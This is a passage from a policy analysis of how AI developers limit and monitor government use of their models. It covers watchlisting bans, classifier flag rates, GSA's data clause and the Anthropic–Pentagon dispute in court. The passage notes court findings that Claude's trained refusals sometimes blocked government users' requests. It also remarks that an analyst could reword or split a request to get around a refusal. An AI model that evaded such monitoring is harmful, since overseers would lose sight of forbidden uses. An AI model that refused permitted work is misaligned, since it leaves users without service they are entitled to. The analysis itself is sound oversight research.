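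An integrator would have to put the same ban in its own contract with the agency. Detecting a breach by the agency is a separate problem.

### Objections to so broad a ban

The watchlist exists to stop people from blowing up planes, and most of the public presumably wants it to work. A ban this broad would stop an analyst from using a model to translate a credible threat if the translation might support a nomination to the watchlist. The analyst might not find a human translator before the threatened flight left.

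The ban could also make the list less fair. The list harms some innocent travellers who share a name with a suspect, and better matching would help them. The exception for correcting errors covers some of these cases, but often nobody knows whether a match is an error until after the check. The ban would also rule out using a model to make the watchlist alert easier to find on a police officer's crowded screen and to state that the alert isn't grounds for an arrest.

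It is hard to estimate how much the ban would reduce safety. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that has criticised the use of AI in these decisions, argues that the government's counterterrorism programmes haven't been meaningfully tested for efficacy, even without AI. If that is right, neither supporters nor opponents of the ban can show whether it would do much damage.

Another objection is that, in practice, one developer's refusal might protect few people, because the FBI already has name-matching software and could run an open-weight model for much of the rest of the work. The developer would still have kept its own product out of watchlisting, which may be all it wanted. But it might lose the agency's other business as a result, including uses that nobody objects to.

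The restriction on outputs might be the hardest for agencies to follow. Agencies share information constantly, and after the September 11 attacks the government set out to make them share more. An official who had used a model to summarise 5,000 documents would have to keep every summary labelled for years, in case another agency later wanted to use one in a nomination. Some agencies would find it simpler not to buy the model.

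A narrower ban would probably be better. It could forbid using the model to suggest new people for a list, to rank people by how suspicious they look, or to combine purchased data on anyone the agency isn't already investigating. The agency could still use it to translate documents and match names. The existing watchlist would keep running much as it does now, with its mistakes, but the ban would prevent the agency from examining everyone in its data before it suspected any of them, which is the most worrying change that language models make possible.

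## Whether a developer can see a forbidden use

A border agency could accept a ban on watchlisting and then break it, and the developer might never find out. Developers can look for forbidden uses by running automated classifiers, reviewing how an account behaves, asking the customer, or relying on their own engineers at the customer's site. A model's refusal of a request can also reveal a forbidden use. The methods available to a developer depend mostly on who runs the model.

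### Classifiers and account reviews

A classifier scores each request or answer on how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is high enough, the system can block the request or flag it for a person to check. Classifiers are cheap enough to run on every request, and they don't depend on the customer's honesty.

A classifier has only the text, and whether a use is forbidden often depends on facts the text doesn't include. Anthropic's tracking ban depends on whether the person consented, and an analyst who asks for a list of someone's flights is unlikely to mention that. OpenAI's rule on law enforcement depends on whether OpenAI approved the work. Much of the work on a watchlist is also ordinary, such as translating emails and matching names. A classifier would mostly catch requests that mention the list or ask the model to rank suspects.

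A developer can learn more from several weeks of an account's activity than from a single request. A request to find everyone who shared a flight with a particular man could come from a fraud investigator or a novelist. An account that makes 40 such requests every morning, each with a passenger list attached, is probably screening travellers.

A developer needs to keep records to detect a forbidden use. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and let some approved customers opt out. Anthropic said that year that it kept flagged requests for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. A government agency can negotiate different periods. If the developer deletes everything after a month, it will probably miss an office that runs a few forbidden searches each quarter.

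### Ten million requests a month

Suppose a developer's government customers send 10 million requests a month, and 1,000 of them are for watchlisting, which the developer's policy forbids. Suppose also that the developer's classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be a good result for a rule this hard to apply.

The classifier correctly flags 950 requests. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000, which adds 99,990 requests that broke no rule. Only about one flag in 106 is correct. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, the developer would need about 21 people working full time.

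Only about one request in 10,000 is for watchlisting, so a classifier with even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. Catching every forbidden request would hardly help, because it would add only 50 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 10,500.

Knowing what each account is for helps much more. Suppose the developer knows which accounts belong to offices that screen travellers, and reviews only the flags from those accounts. These offices send 50,000 requests a month, including 900 of the 1,000 watchlisting requests.

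| | All accounts | Screening offices only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Watchlisting requests | 1,000 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | 491 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 64% |
| Watchlisting requests missed | 50 | 145 |

The developer misses more of the forbidden requests, but one person could check all the flags in just over a week.

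The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a screening office's permitted requests look much like its forbidden ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of those permitted requests, only 15% of its flags would be correct. That is still about 16 times better than reviewing every account.

A developer could also count each account's flags without reading the flagged requests. An ordinary office that sends 2,000 requests a month would get about 20 false alarms. An office that used 300 of its 2,000 requests for watchlisting would get about 302 flags. Any one of those flags could be a mistake, but false alarms alone would be unlikely to produce that many.

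Counting flags works less well when an integrator sends all its customers' requests through one account. A million requests a month would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and the developer could easily mistake one office's extra 285 flags for normal variation. The developer could require the integrator to label each request by customer, but the customers might object.

### Questions, engineers and refusals

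An agency knows things that no classifier can detect, such as its purpose and legal authority. Anthropic's schedule terms with Carahsoft require agencies to answer reasonable questions about their compliance, but an agency that is breaking the rules has a reason to answer vaguely. Officials might also sincerely describe a watchlist as "risk management".

Asking can also damage trust in the developer. Anthropic's question to Palantir after the Maduro raid made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic. A developer might do better to send every customer the same questions every quarter, so that no one could take them as a reaction to a particular operation.

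A developer's engineers at the customer's site can see what people use the model for. OpenAI has engineers with security clearances who help the Pentagon use its models. But a clearance doesn't allow an engineer to tell uncleared colleagues about classified work. An engineer who saw analysts building files on protesters could object to the officials in charge, but might be unable to tell OpenAI's lawyers enough for them to act on the contract. OpenAI also has cleared safety researchers whom the engineer could tell. A small agency that orders ChatGPT through a reseller is unlikely to have an OpenAI engineer on site.

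A refusal stops a request, but the developer learns about it only if the system records it or somebody complains. When Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts in 2025, Anthropic and its partners would have had to learn what the agency was trying to do to fix the problem. An analyst with something to hide would just reword the request or split it into smaller steps.

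GSA may also forbid some refusals. The ban on refusals in its March draft seemed to be missing from the June version, but Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions left largely unchanged in June, so the final clause may well contain it. If it does, an agency would have a stronger argument that a supplier can't cite its usage policy to refuse work within the order. A classifier that only flags requests wouldn't break the ban, because it doesn't refuse anything, but GSA's rules on government data might limit what the developer can do with the flags.

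### What the developer can see on each route

A developer that runs its own service processes every request, so it could in principle combine classifiers, account reviews and human reviewers to detect forbidden uses. The contract may limit what the developer's staff can read. OpenAI's addendum for its FedRAMP service also leaves some monitoring to agencies that build applications on its models.

On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic gets at most usage information from AWS, so it might notice that use of Claude was rising without knowing why. AWS is better placed to detect watchlisting but has less reason to look for it, because its own rules forbid only unlawful tracking. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on Azure, has more reason than AWS to look, because its code of conduct forbids some kinds of profiling even when they are legal.

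How much a developer can see varies between classified networks. The California district court found that Anthropic couldn't see even the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring system recorded. OpenAI says it controls the classifiers on its classified service. If so, it can see much more than Anthropic could, although only staff with the right clearance could read a flagged request.

If an agency runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the developer can't see how the agency uses the model. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the agency can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

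| Who runs the model | What the developer can see |
|---|---|
| The developer, for an agency's own account | Requests, answers and account patterns, as far as the contract allows |
| The developer, for an integrator's account | Requests and answers, but perhaps not which agency sent them |
| A cloud provider | Some usage information, but not the content of requests |
| A classified network | Nothing in Anthropic's case; flagged requests in OpenAI's, by its own account |
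| The agency, using downloaded weights | Nothing |

### The strike on Minab

A US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the military's targeting ran on Palantir's Maven system and that Anthropic supplied its language model.

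In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision.

Claude may have had no role. Poulson cites CNN's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the school as a military target was at least partly to blame, and that kind of error can happen without a language model. Amodei might also have had legal reasons to say little about a classified system. But the statement is plausible because it fits the court's finding about Claude Gov.

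Anthropic had months to look into one of the most heavily scrutinised strikes of the war, and its chief executive still couldn't say whether its model was involved. A mistaken nomination to a watchlist would attract no such scrutiny, so Anthropic would be even less likely to learn that Claude had helped with it.

### GSA's "eyes off" rules

When the government buys through GSA, the agency's AI clause may also stop a developer from using information it could technically collect. The clause's limits on human access to government data changed considerably between drafts.

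GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. People could review the data only when strictly necessary to provide the AI system or respond to an incident. The supplier had to log and justify each access and let the government see the log.

According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft replaced this with specific technical controls. Systems had to process data "without human content review", access controls had to prevent staff from viewing it, and audit logs had to track activity without capturing the data. Under that version, a classifier could have flagged the 1,346 requests from screening offices, but no one at the developer could have opened them to check which flags were right.

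GSA seems to have loosened the rule in the final clause. Will reports that it expands access to government data to include companies that provide cloud hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. They could hardly use that access if every order strictly followed June's controls.

It is unclear whether looking for forbidden uses is necessary to perform the contract. If the contract includes the usage policy, the developer could argue that enforcing the policy is part of performing it. The agency could reply that Claude summarises documents just as well when nobody checks what the summaries are for. The agency probably has the better argument unless its order mentions monitoring. The developer could also describe its reviews as security work, but "security" more naturally means protecting the system from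 intruders than checking on the customer.

### Why the pattern of use is protected too

GSA's clause also protects "government usage context", the records of AI use that reveal how an agency works or what it is doing out of public view. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the definition also covers records that reveal this only when combined, and inferences about the government's workloads, priorities and methods.

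In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) criticised the June draft for using the phrase without defining it. The article also explains why GSA would want to protect such records. A company can keep its promise not to train on an agency's data and still learn a lot from how the agency uses a model. Tillipman's examples of revealing records include refusal patterns, a spike in activity at one agency, and repeated use of a single feature.

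A developer would also use those records to find watchlisting. In the earlier example, the count of 302 flags doesn't include travellers' names or the text of any request, but it suggests that the office is screening people, so it seems to fit the definition of usage context. Counting flags by account is the best way to deal with false alarms, but the clause may restrict what the developer can do with the counts.

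A developer could argue that classifier scores are "technical system-level generated information", which the final clause excludes from the data outputs it protects. The drafts, though, excluded similar data only if it contained no usage context. Under that test, a single score separated from the account that produced it would probably be excluded, but a month of scores for a named border office probably wouldn't be.

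Under the June draft, as Tillipman describes it, a contractor could still use government data to perform the contract, to provide support, and for anything else the contracting officer authorised in writing. But the draft specifically forbade using the data to inform the contractor's strategy or operations, according to Letson and colleagues.

This could prevent a developer from acting on what it finds. Suppose OpenAI notices the 302 flags and decides not to renew the office's order. Refusing to renew is often a developer's most practical remedy, but it is also a business decision based on government data. If the final clause kept June's limits on use, the office could argue that OpenAI's decision broke the clause.

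Tillipman identifies a weakness in these rules that might help the developer. The contractor makes the initial decision, inside its own systems, about whether a record is protected, and the June draft didn't require it to document that decision. A developer that treated its scores as ordinary technical data might therefore go unchallenged for years. But it would have to disclose the scores to use them against the agency, and the agency could then question whether the developer should have had them.

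### The case for keeping developers out

The security argument for these rules is strong. If a foreign intelligence service broke into a developer's monitoring records, it could learn which people and places American investigators were interested in. A sudden increase in requests about one port might reveal an operation before it began, even if the intruder never saw a document.

Human review also reduces the privacy of the people in the files. A reviewer checking whether an analyst had improperly profiled a traveller might read the traveller's messages, medical details and immigration history, so a second group of strangers would see those records.

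Civil liberties advocates, who are usually wary of government surveillance, see value in GSA's data rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final terms establish "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data", according to Will.

GSA also has a commercial reason for the rules. A company that knows which tasks an agency is struggling with could use that knowledge to sell the agency more products. An agency might reasonably refuse to give the company that advantage, even if the company also wants the information to check for misuse.

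A developer and an agency could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on monitoring in advance. The contracting officer could authorise the developer to run a watchlisting classifier and receive a monthly count of flags, and a cleared official from outside the office could read the flagged requests. Sorting records this way is feasible, since Tillipman says that USAi, GSA's own AI service, already has different retention and use rules for different types of system data.

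This arrangement would protect the files, but it would leave the government checking its own compliance. The developer would know that an office had 302 flags and would have to trust the official who said they were all mistakes. An agency also has little reason to accept any monitoring unless the developer insists on it before the sale.

### What agency inventories leave out

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, which could give some information to a developer that can't monitor its own model, as well as to journalists and campaigners. Agencies mark some systems as "high-impact", generally because they can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The inventories usually leave out national security systems.

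AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows how little these inventories may reveal about suppliers. Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of 445 high-impact systems, and some of those entries don't identify anyone. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" for four facial recognition systems. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" for three licence plate readers and for a tool that translates text and detects objects. The US Marshals Service entered "Vendor proprietary" for an "Open Source Investigative Tool".

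A vendor's name may not identify the developer either. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lists NexisXplore as the vendor for its analysis of social media and other open sources, but the entry doesn't show whether the product contains another company's language model. According to ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people, ICE gets NEC's technology through CBP and has no contract with NEC. Few entries give this much detail about who supplies whom.

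The inventories do identify some uses of OpenAI's models. The Drug Enforcement Administration lists OpenAI as the vendor for a pilot chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policy, and the Social Security Administration lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two tools. OpenAI could check those descriptions against its usage policies. But agencies write the descriptions, and an agency that described a watchlisting tool as "document search" would give OpenAI no reason to ask about it.

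### OpenAI's Cyber Command contract

Government spending records can show who bought a model, but even a large purchase can go almost unnoticed. Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. It was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government at the time, about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under its much better-known 2025 agreement with OpenAI. The only other seemingly human-written discussion Poulson found was a LinkedIn post by Procure.FYI, a company that analyses government purchasing.

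The contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. That announcement could still be accurate, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command and the NSA are close, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both at once. Someone who read only the announcement would probably not have guessed that OpenAI was already training cyberwarfare staff.

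The record also doesn't show what the staff did after the training. They might have used a model to write reports or to plan attacks on foreign networks, and "AI platform training" would describe the contract in either case.

Poulson partly blames the rules governing other transaction agreements, which don't appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending website. People could look them up in the Federal Procurement Data System, but in late February 2026 its main website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, another government site. Viewing the Cyber Command contract there requires a Login.gov account, and the site limits automated searches.

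The contract data is still available to anyone who creates an account, and the older system's API still worked when Poulson wrote. But requiring an account discourages casual browsing, and limits on automated searches make it harder to compare thousands of contracts, which is how a researcher might find an unannounced one.

Some of the records are also false. A subaward is money that a contractor passes on to one of its suppliers, so the public might see in these records that an integrator paid a developer for a model. But a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI into the government's databases to demonstrate a weakness, and Poulson found that both were still published. A journalist who found such a payment would have to confirm it some other way.

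### Lawsuits and the press

Freedom-of-information suits can produce documents that no database contains, as The Intercept's suit over the Pentagon's AI agreements did. But a contract shows only what an agency may do with a model, and to find a breach, a developer needs to know what the agency did.

The agency's own usage records would be more useful. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to give agencies tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed their data. An inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency, could examine such records without sending them to the developer. A journalist who requested records from a watchlisting office would probably get very little, because agencies can withhold classified material and many law enforcement records.

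The press has sometimes done better than the developer's own monitoring at finding out how a model is used, as with Claude's reported use in the Maduro raid. But journalists heard about that use because the raid was famous and people inside the government were willing to talk. Watchlisting is routine office work, which is less likely to attract press attention. A traveller questioned for three hours at an airport has no way of knowing that a model helped put them on a watchlist, and so has no reason to complain to its developer.

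## What happened when a developer refused

Most of what the public knows about developers refusing government work concerns Anthropic. The company turned away police contractors in 2025 and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. After the second refusal, the government cut off Claude even at agencies that had no part in the dispute.

### The contractors Anthropic turned away

In September 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for work that the company's usage policy forbade, including surveillance. Trump administration officials complained that the policy was vague enough for Anthropic to interpret as it liked. They also suspected the company of enforcing it selectively, for political reasons.

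The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since Anthropic had just rewritten its law enforcement rules to make them clearer. The charge of selective enforcement is harder to assess because Anthropic can keep its government exceptions secret, so a contractor it turned down can't tell whether a competitor got permission for similar work. This secrecy spares Anthropic from explaining individual decisions, but also makes an accusation of favouritism difficult to answer.

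These refusals were easy to enforce because the contractors asked first, so Anthropic didn't have to detect a breach or suspend anyone. A contractor that already had access to Claude through a cloud provider could have started the work without asking, and Anthropic might never have noticed. The contractors could also take the work to another developer.

The refusals annoyed officials, but Claude stayed in the GSA catalogue that it had joined a month earlier.

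### The deadline of 27 February

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic wanted to keep only two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 to drop the exceptions by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and prevent other agencies from working with it.

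Hegseth also mentioned the option of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. That would have meant declaring the company essential to national security, whereas the designation would have declared it a threat.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

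At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, although agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that supplied boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. But Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still running in the military's Maven system.

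### How a defence dispute reached civilian agencies

On the day of Trump's post, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, its platform for trying out AI models. This also ended the OneGov offer, because agencies could order it only through the schedule. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

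Other agencies followed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Treasury ended its use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools. Part of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders.

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, but GSA's central catalogue made it easy to extend the dispute to these civilian agencies. A developer that sells to hundreds of offices through one schedule can lose access to all of them when GSA removes one entry.

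The ban also affected products that contained Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them.

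### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and challenges to each go to a different court. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier that might sabotage or subvert government technology. Officials must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The laws differ in who can count as a risk.

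| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of an agency |
| What it covers | National security systems | An agency's information technology, including subcontracts |
| Court in Anthropic's case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
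| Position in November 2026 | Designation ruled unlawful | Exclusion upheld, with a request for rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that paused Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the designation under section 3252. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* summarises the court's view that Congress wrote the section to deal with covert sabotage, "not overt positions taken by vendors during commercial negotiations".

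By then the government had retreated from part of Hegseth's announcement. It had conceded that it wouldn't terminate contractors for using Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*.

The injunction took effect on 2 April. GSA restored Claude the next day, and by 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log in again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

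But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and favoured the government. Civilian agencies could now buy Claude, but defence contractors still couldn't use it on Pentagon contracts.

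On 27 August Lin issued a final ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. Lin also ruled that eight civilian agencies had exceeded their legal authority by ordering an end to their use of Claude. Anthropic lost that claim against five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the evidence didn't show that they had made final decisions. It still won its free speech and due process claims against those five. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers.

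In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The exclusion under the 2018 Act was still in force and Lin had no power to review it, so Michael was not defying the court, though he sounded as if he was.

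The D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

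The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Refusing a term or criticising the government

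The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded a supplier for rejecting a contract term it considered essential.

Lin's account relies heavily on timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The private negotiations were polite. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the press began covering the dispute, and the bans came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and in it he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

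Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were very close to a deal. This is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government argued that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if Anthropic's public statements had been the problem. Lin thought it more likely that the government had intended to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly sign a contract with it.

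The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had grounds to worry that Claude might not perform when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and they had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked (opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file). The court also held that the exclusion didn't violate the First Amendment, because rejecting a contract term was different from campaigning for AI regulation.

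A commander needs to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. But this reasoning could apply to almost any commercial model, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If a disclosed restriction can count as a supply chain risk, an agency could use the 2018 Act against any developer that won't remove one.

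The courts also differed in how they described Anthropic's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated it as part of a dispute over whether Anthropic's rules barred the use, and said it left the Pentagon unsure whether it could rely on Claude. But Michael's own memorandum describes the use as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the bans that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

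If both companies and the Pentagon read the contract the same way, the uncertainty can't have been about that operation, though the Pentagon could still reasonably have worried about future operations.

Michael also objected to how Anthropic would grant exceptions. According to him, the company's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations, while Lin saw it as only an offer to permit exceptions to a usage policy.

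Both descriptions seem fair. A ban with an exception is more flexible than a ban without one, but someone at the company has to be available to decide when the exception applies. The same problem would arise if an FBI analyst needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude on a watchlist nomination two hours before a flight. A developer could avoid this by defining the exceptions in the contract, so that officials could apply them without asking the company.

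### What the rulings leave the government free to do

Neither court required the government to buy Claude or to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the injunction left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. An agency can still insist on a term allowing all lawful uses and buy from someone else if the developer refuses.

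The litigation was about what the government can do to a developer that refuses, beyond no longer buying from it. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, Palantir can still build Claude into a product it sells to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon excludes Anthropic under the 2018 Act, it can forbid Palantir to use Claude in that work, so exclusion blocks resale as well as direct sales.

The 2018 Act also applies outside the Pentagon. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants a model to choose travellers for a watchlist, and Anthropic refuses. The department can buy a different model. Under Lin's ruling, the government can't order every other agency to drop Claude because Anthropic criticised the watchlist in public. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department might be able to exclude Claude from its own contracts and subcontracts if its secretary found that the refusal threatened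 national security.

That finding would probably be harder to defend than the Pentagon's. The department would have to explain why switching to another model for this one task wasn't enough. It would also lack the Pentagon's argument about an active war, which clearly influenced the D.C. Circuit in April. Still, a developer that refuses a watchlisting contract now risks losing other work at the same agency.

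### Anthropic's return to OneGov

Anthropic got back into GSA's catalogue through a court order. In its statement on the injunction, GSA said it was restoring the position as it stood before 27 February. It mentioned no new agreement about how agencies could use Claude. The original OneGov offer became available again, and GSA later extended it by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

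The agreement of 27 October replaced that offer with a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the interface agencies use to build their own tools. Agencies can get the discount through the schedule or directly from Anthropic, which expects to extend it to cloud providers within months. Anthropic is also setting up a programme to help agencies adopt Claude.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Wilkinson's report describes what limits on use come with the discount. GSA's AI clause had taken effect eight days earlier, and OpenAI's new OneGov deal incorporates GSA's AI terms, so Anthropic's deal may do the same. If it does, the clause would override the usage policy where the two conflict, but it probably wouldn't give agencies a right to every lawful use.

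Some evidence suggests that Anthropic didn't give up its policy to get the deal. It announced stricter rules on surveillance and law enforcement on 8 October, less than three weeks before the agreement, and they took effect in November. GSA was therefore willing to sign with a company that had just tightened the kind of rule officials complained about in 2025. But Anthropic may have made unpublished exceptions, so the published policy doesn't show what any agency agreed to.

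Anthropic's relations with civilian agencies seem to have recovered. Wilkinson described them as apparently solid and linked to coverage of a no-bid contract that the Department of Health and Human Services awarded to Anthropic. The department had announced in February that it was disabling Claude.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was deploying OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with little disruption, according to MeriTalk. Defence offices and contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software.

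Anthropic's direct loss may have been fairly small. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, which had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

The wider bans could have cost far more. Anthropic told the court that if they stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These are Anthropic's own estimates, made to win a lawsuit, though the government didn't rebut them. Most of the loss would have come from other customers being scared away, and Lin's injunction prevented much of that.

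Civilian sales may be worth more than the lost agreement. The October discount will save governments an estimated $1 billion, according to Anthropic. If that is 40% of the normal price, governments would pay $1.5 billion for purchases that would normally cost $2.5 billion. These figures are based on forecast demand, and nobody has to buy a minimum amount.

Anthropic also reports that about 500 government organisations in the US use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February. It doesn't give the starting number, and the product became generally available only on 30 September, so the increase may be from a low base. Still, the figures suggest the dispute didn't permanently drive away most civilian customers.

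The quality of Anthropic's models probably helped. In April the company gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

A developer with a weaker model would have less protection. It would need enough money to litigate in two courts for most of a year, and enough other customers to survive losing the government's business in the meantime. A start-up that sells mainly to agencies through one reseller might have given in by the afternoon of 27 February.

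Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the government can do. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the bans (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*), and by May eight companies had agreed to supply AI for lawful operational use. The Pentagon no longer needs Claude if it wants to analyse purchased data about Americans.

The public argument may have affected those other deals. OpenAI added its ban on intentional domestic surveillance three days after the break, when many people were comparing its terms with the ones Anthropic had rejected. It might not have asked for the extra wording if Anthropic had quietly signed. But the ban has gaps, and we can't know what the Pentagon would have accepted from OpenAI without the dispute.

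Other developers may also have learned to refuse less openly. Trade associations told the California court that government contractors feared the government would treat them the same way, without any prior finding or process. Lin's ruling protects a developer that criticises the government in public, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling offers little reassurance to one that refuses a contract term.

### Refusing a contract and suspending a customer

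In both disputes Anthropic refused permission in advance. It declined the contractors' requests in 2025 and wouldn't agree to the Pentagon's new term in 2026. It didn't suspend an agency in either case for breaking a rule the agency had already accepted. The agencies cut Anthropic off, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon leave.

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Lin found that Anthropic couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before using. The government later dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

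So if the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans in 2025, Anthropic could have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model, but it couldn't have switched Claude off.

Anthropic has more technical control when it runs the service itself, as it can for a civilian agency. But its schedule terms would probably still require it to keep serving a federal agency during a dispute over a breach. Avue did suspend service to the FDA, but only until the agency asked for it back.

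A developer has the best chance of enforcing a restriction before it supplies the model, when it can still refuse, as Anthropic did with contractors in 2025.

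## Who should set the limits, and what public rules already require

A developer that refuses to supply a model limits what the government can do, at least until the government finds another supplier. The Pentagon considers this an intrusion on elected government, while Anthropic sees it as an ordinary choice for a seller. Procurement scholars and civil liberties groups would mostly prefer Congress to set the limits.

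### The Pentagon's case

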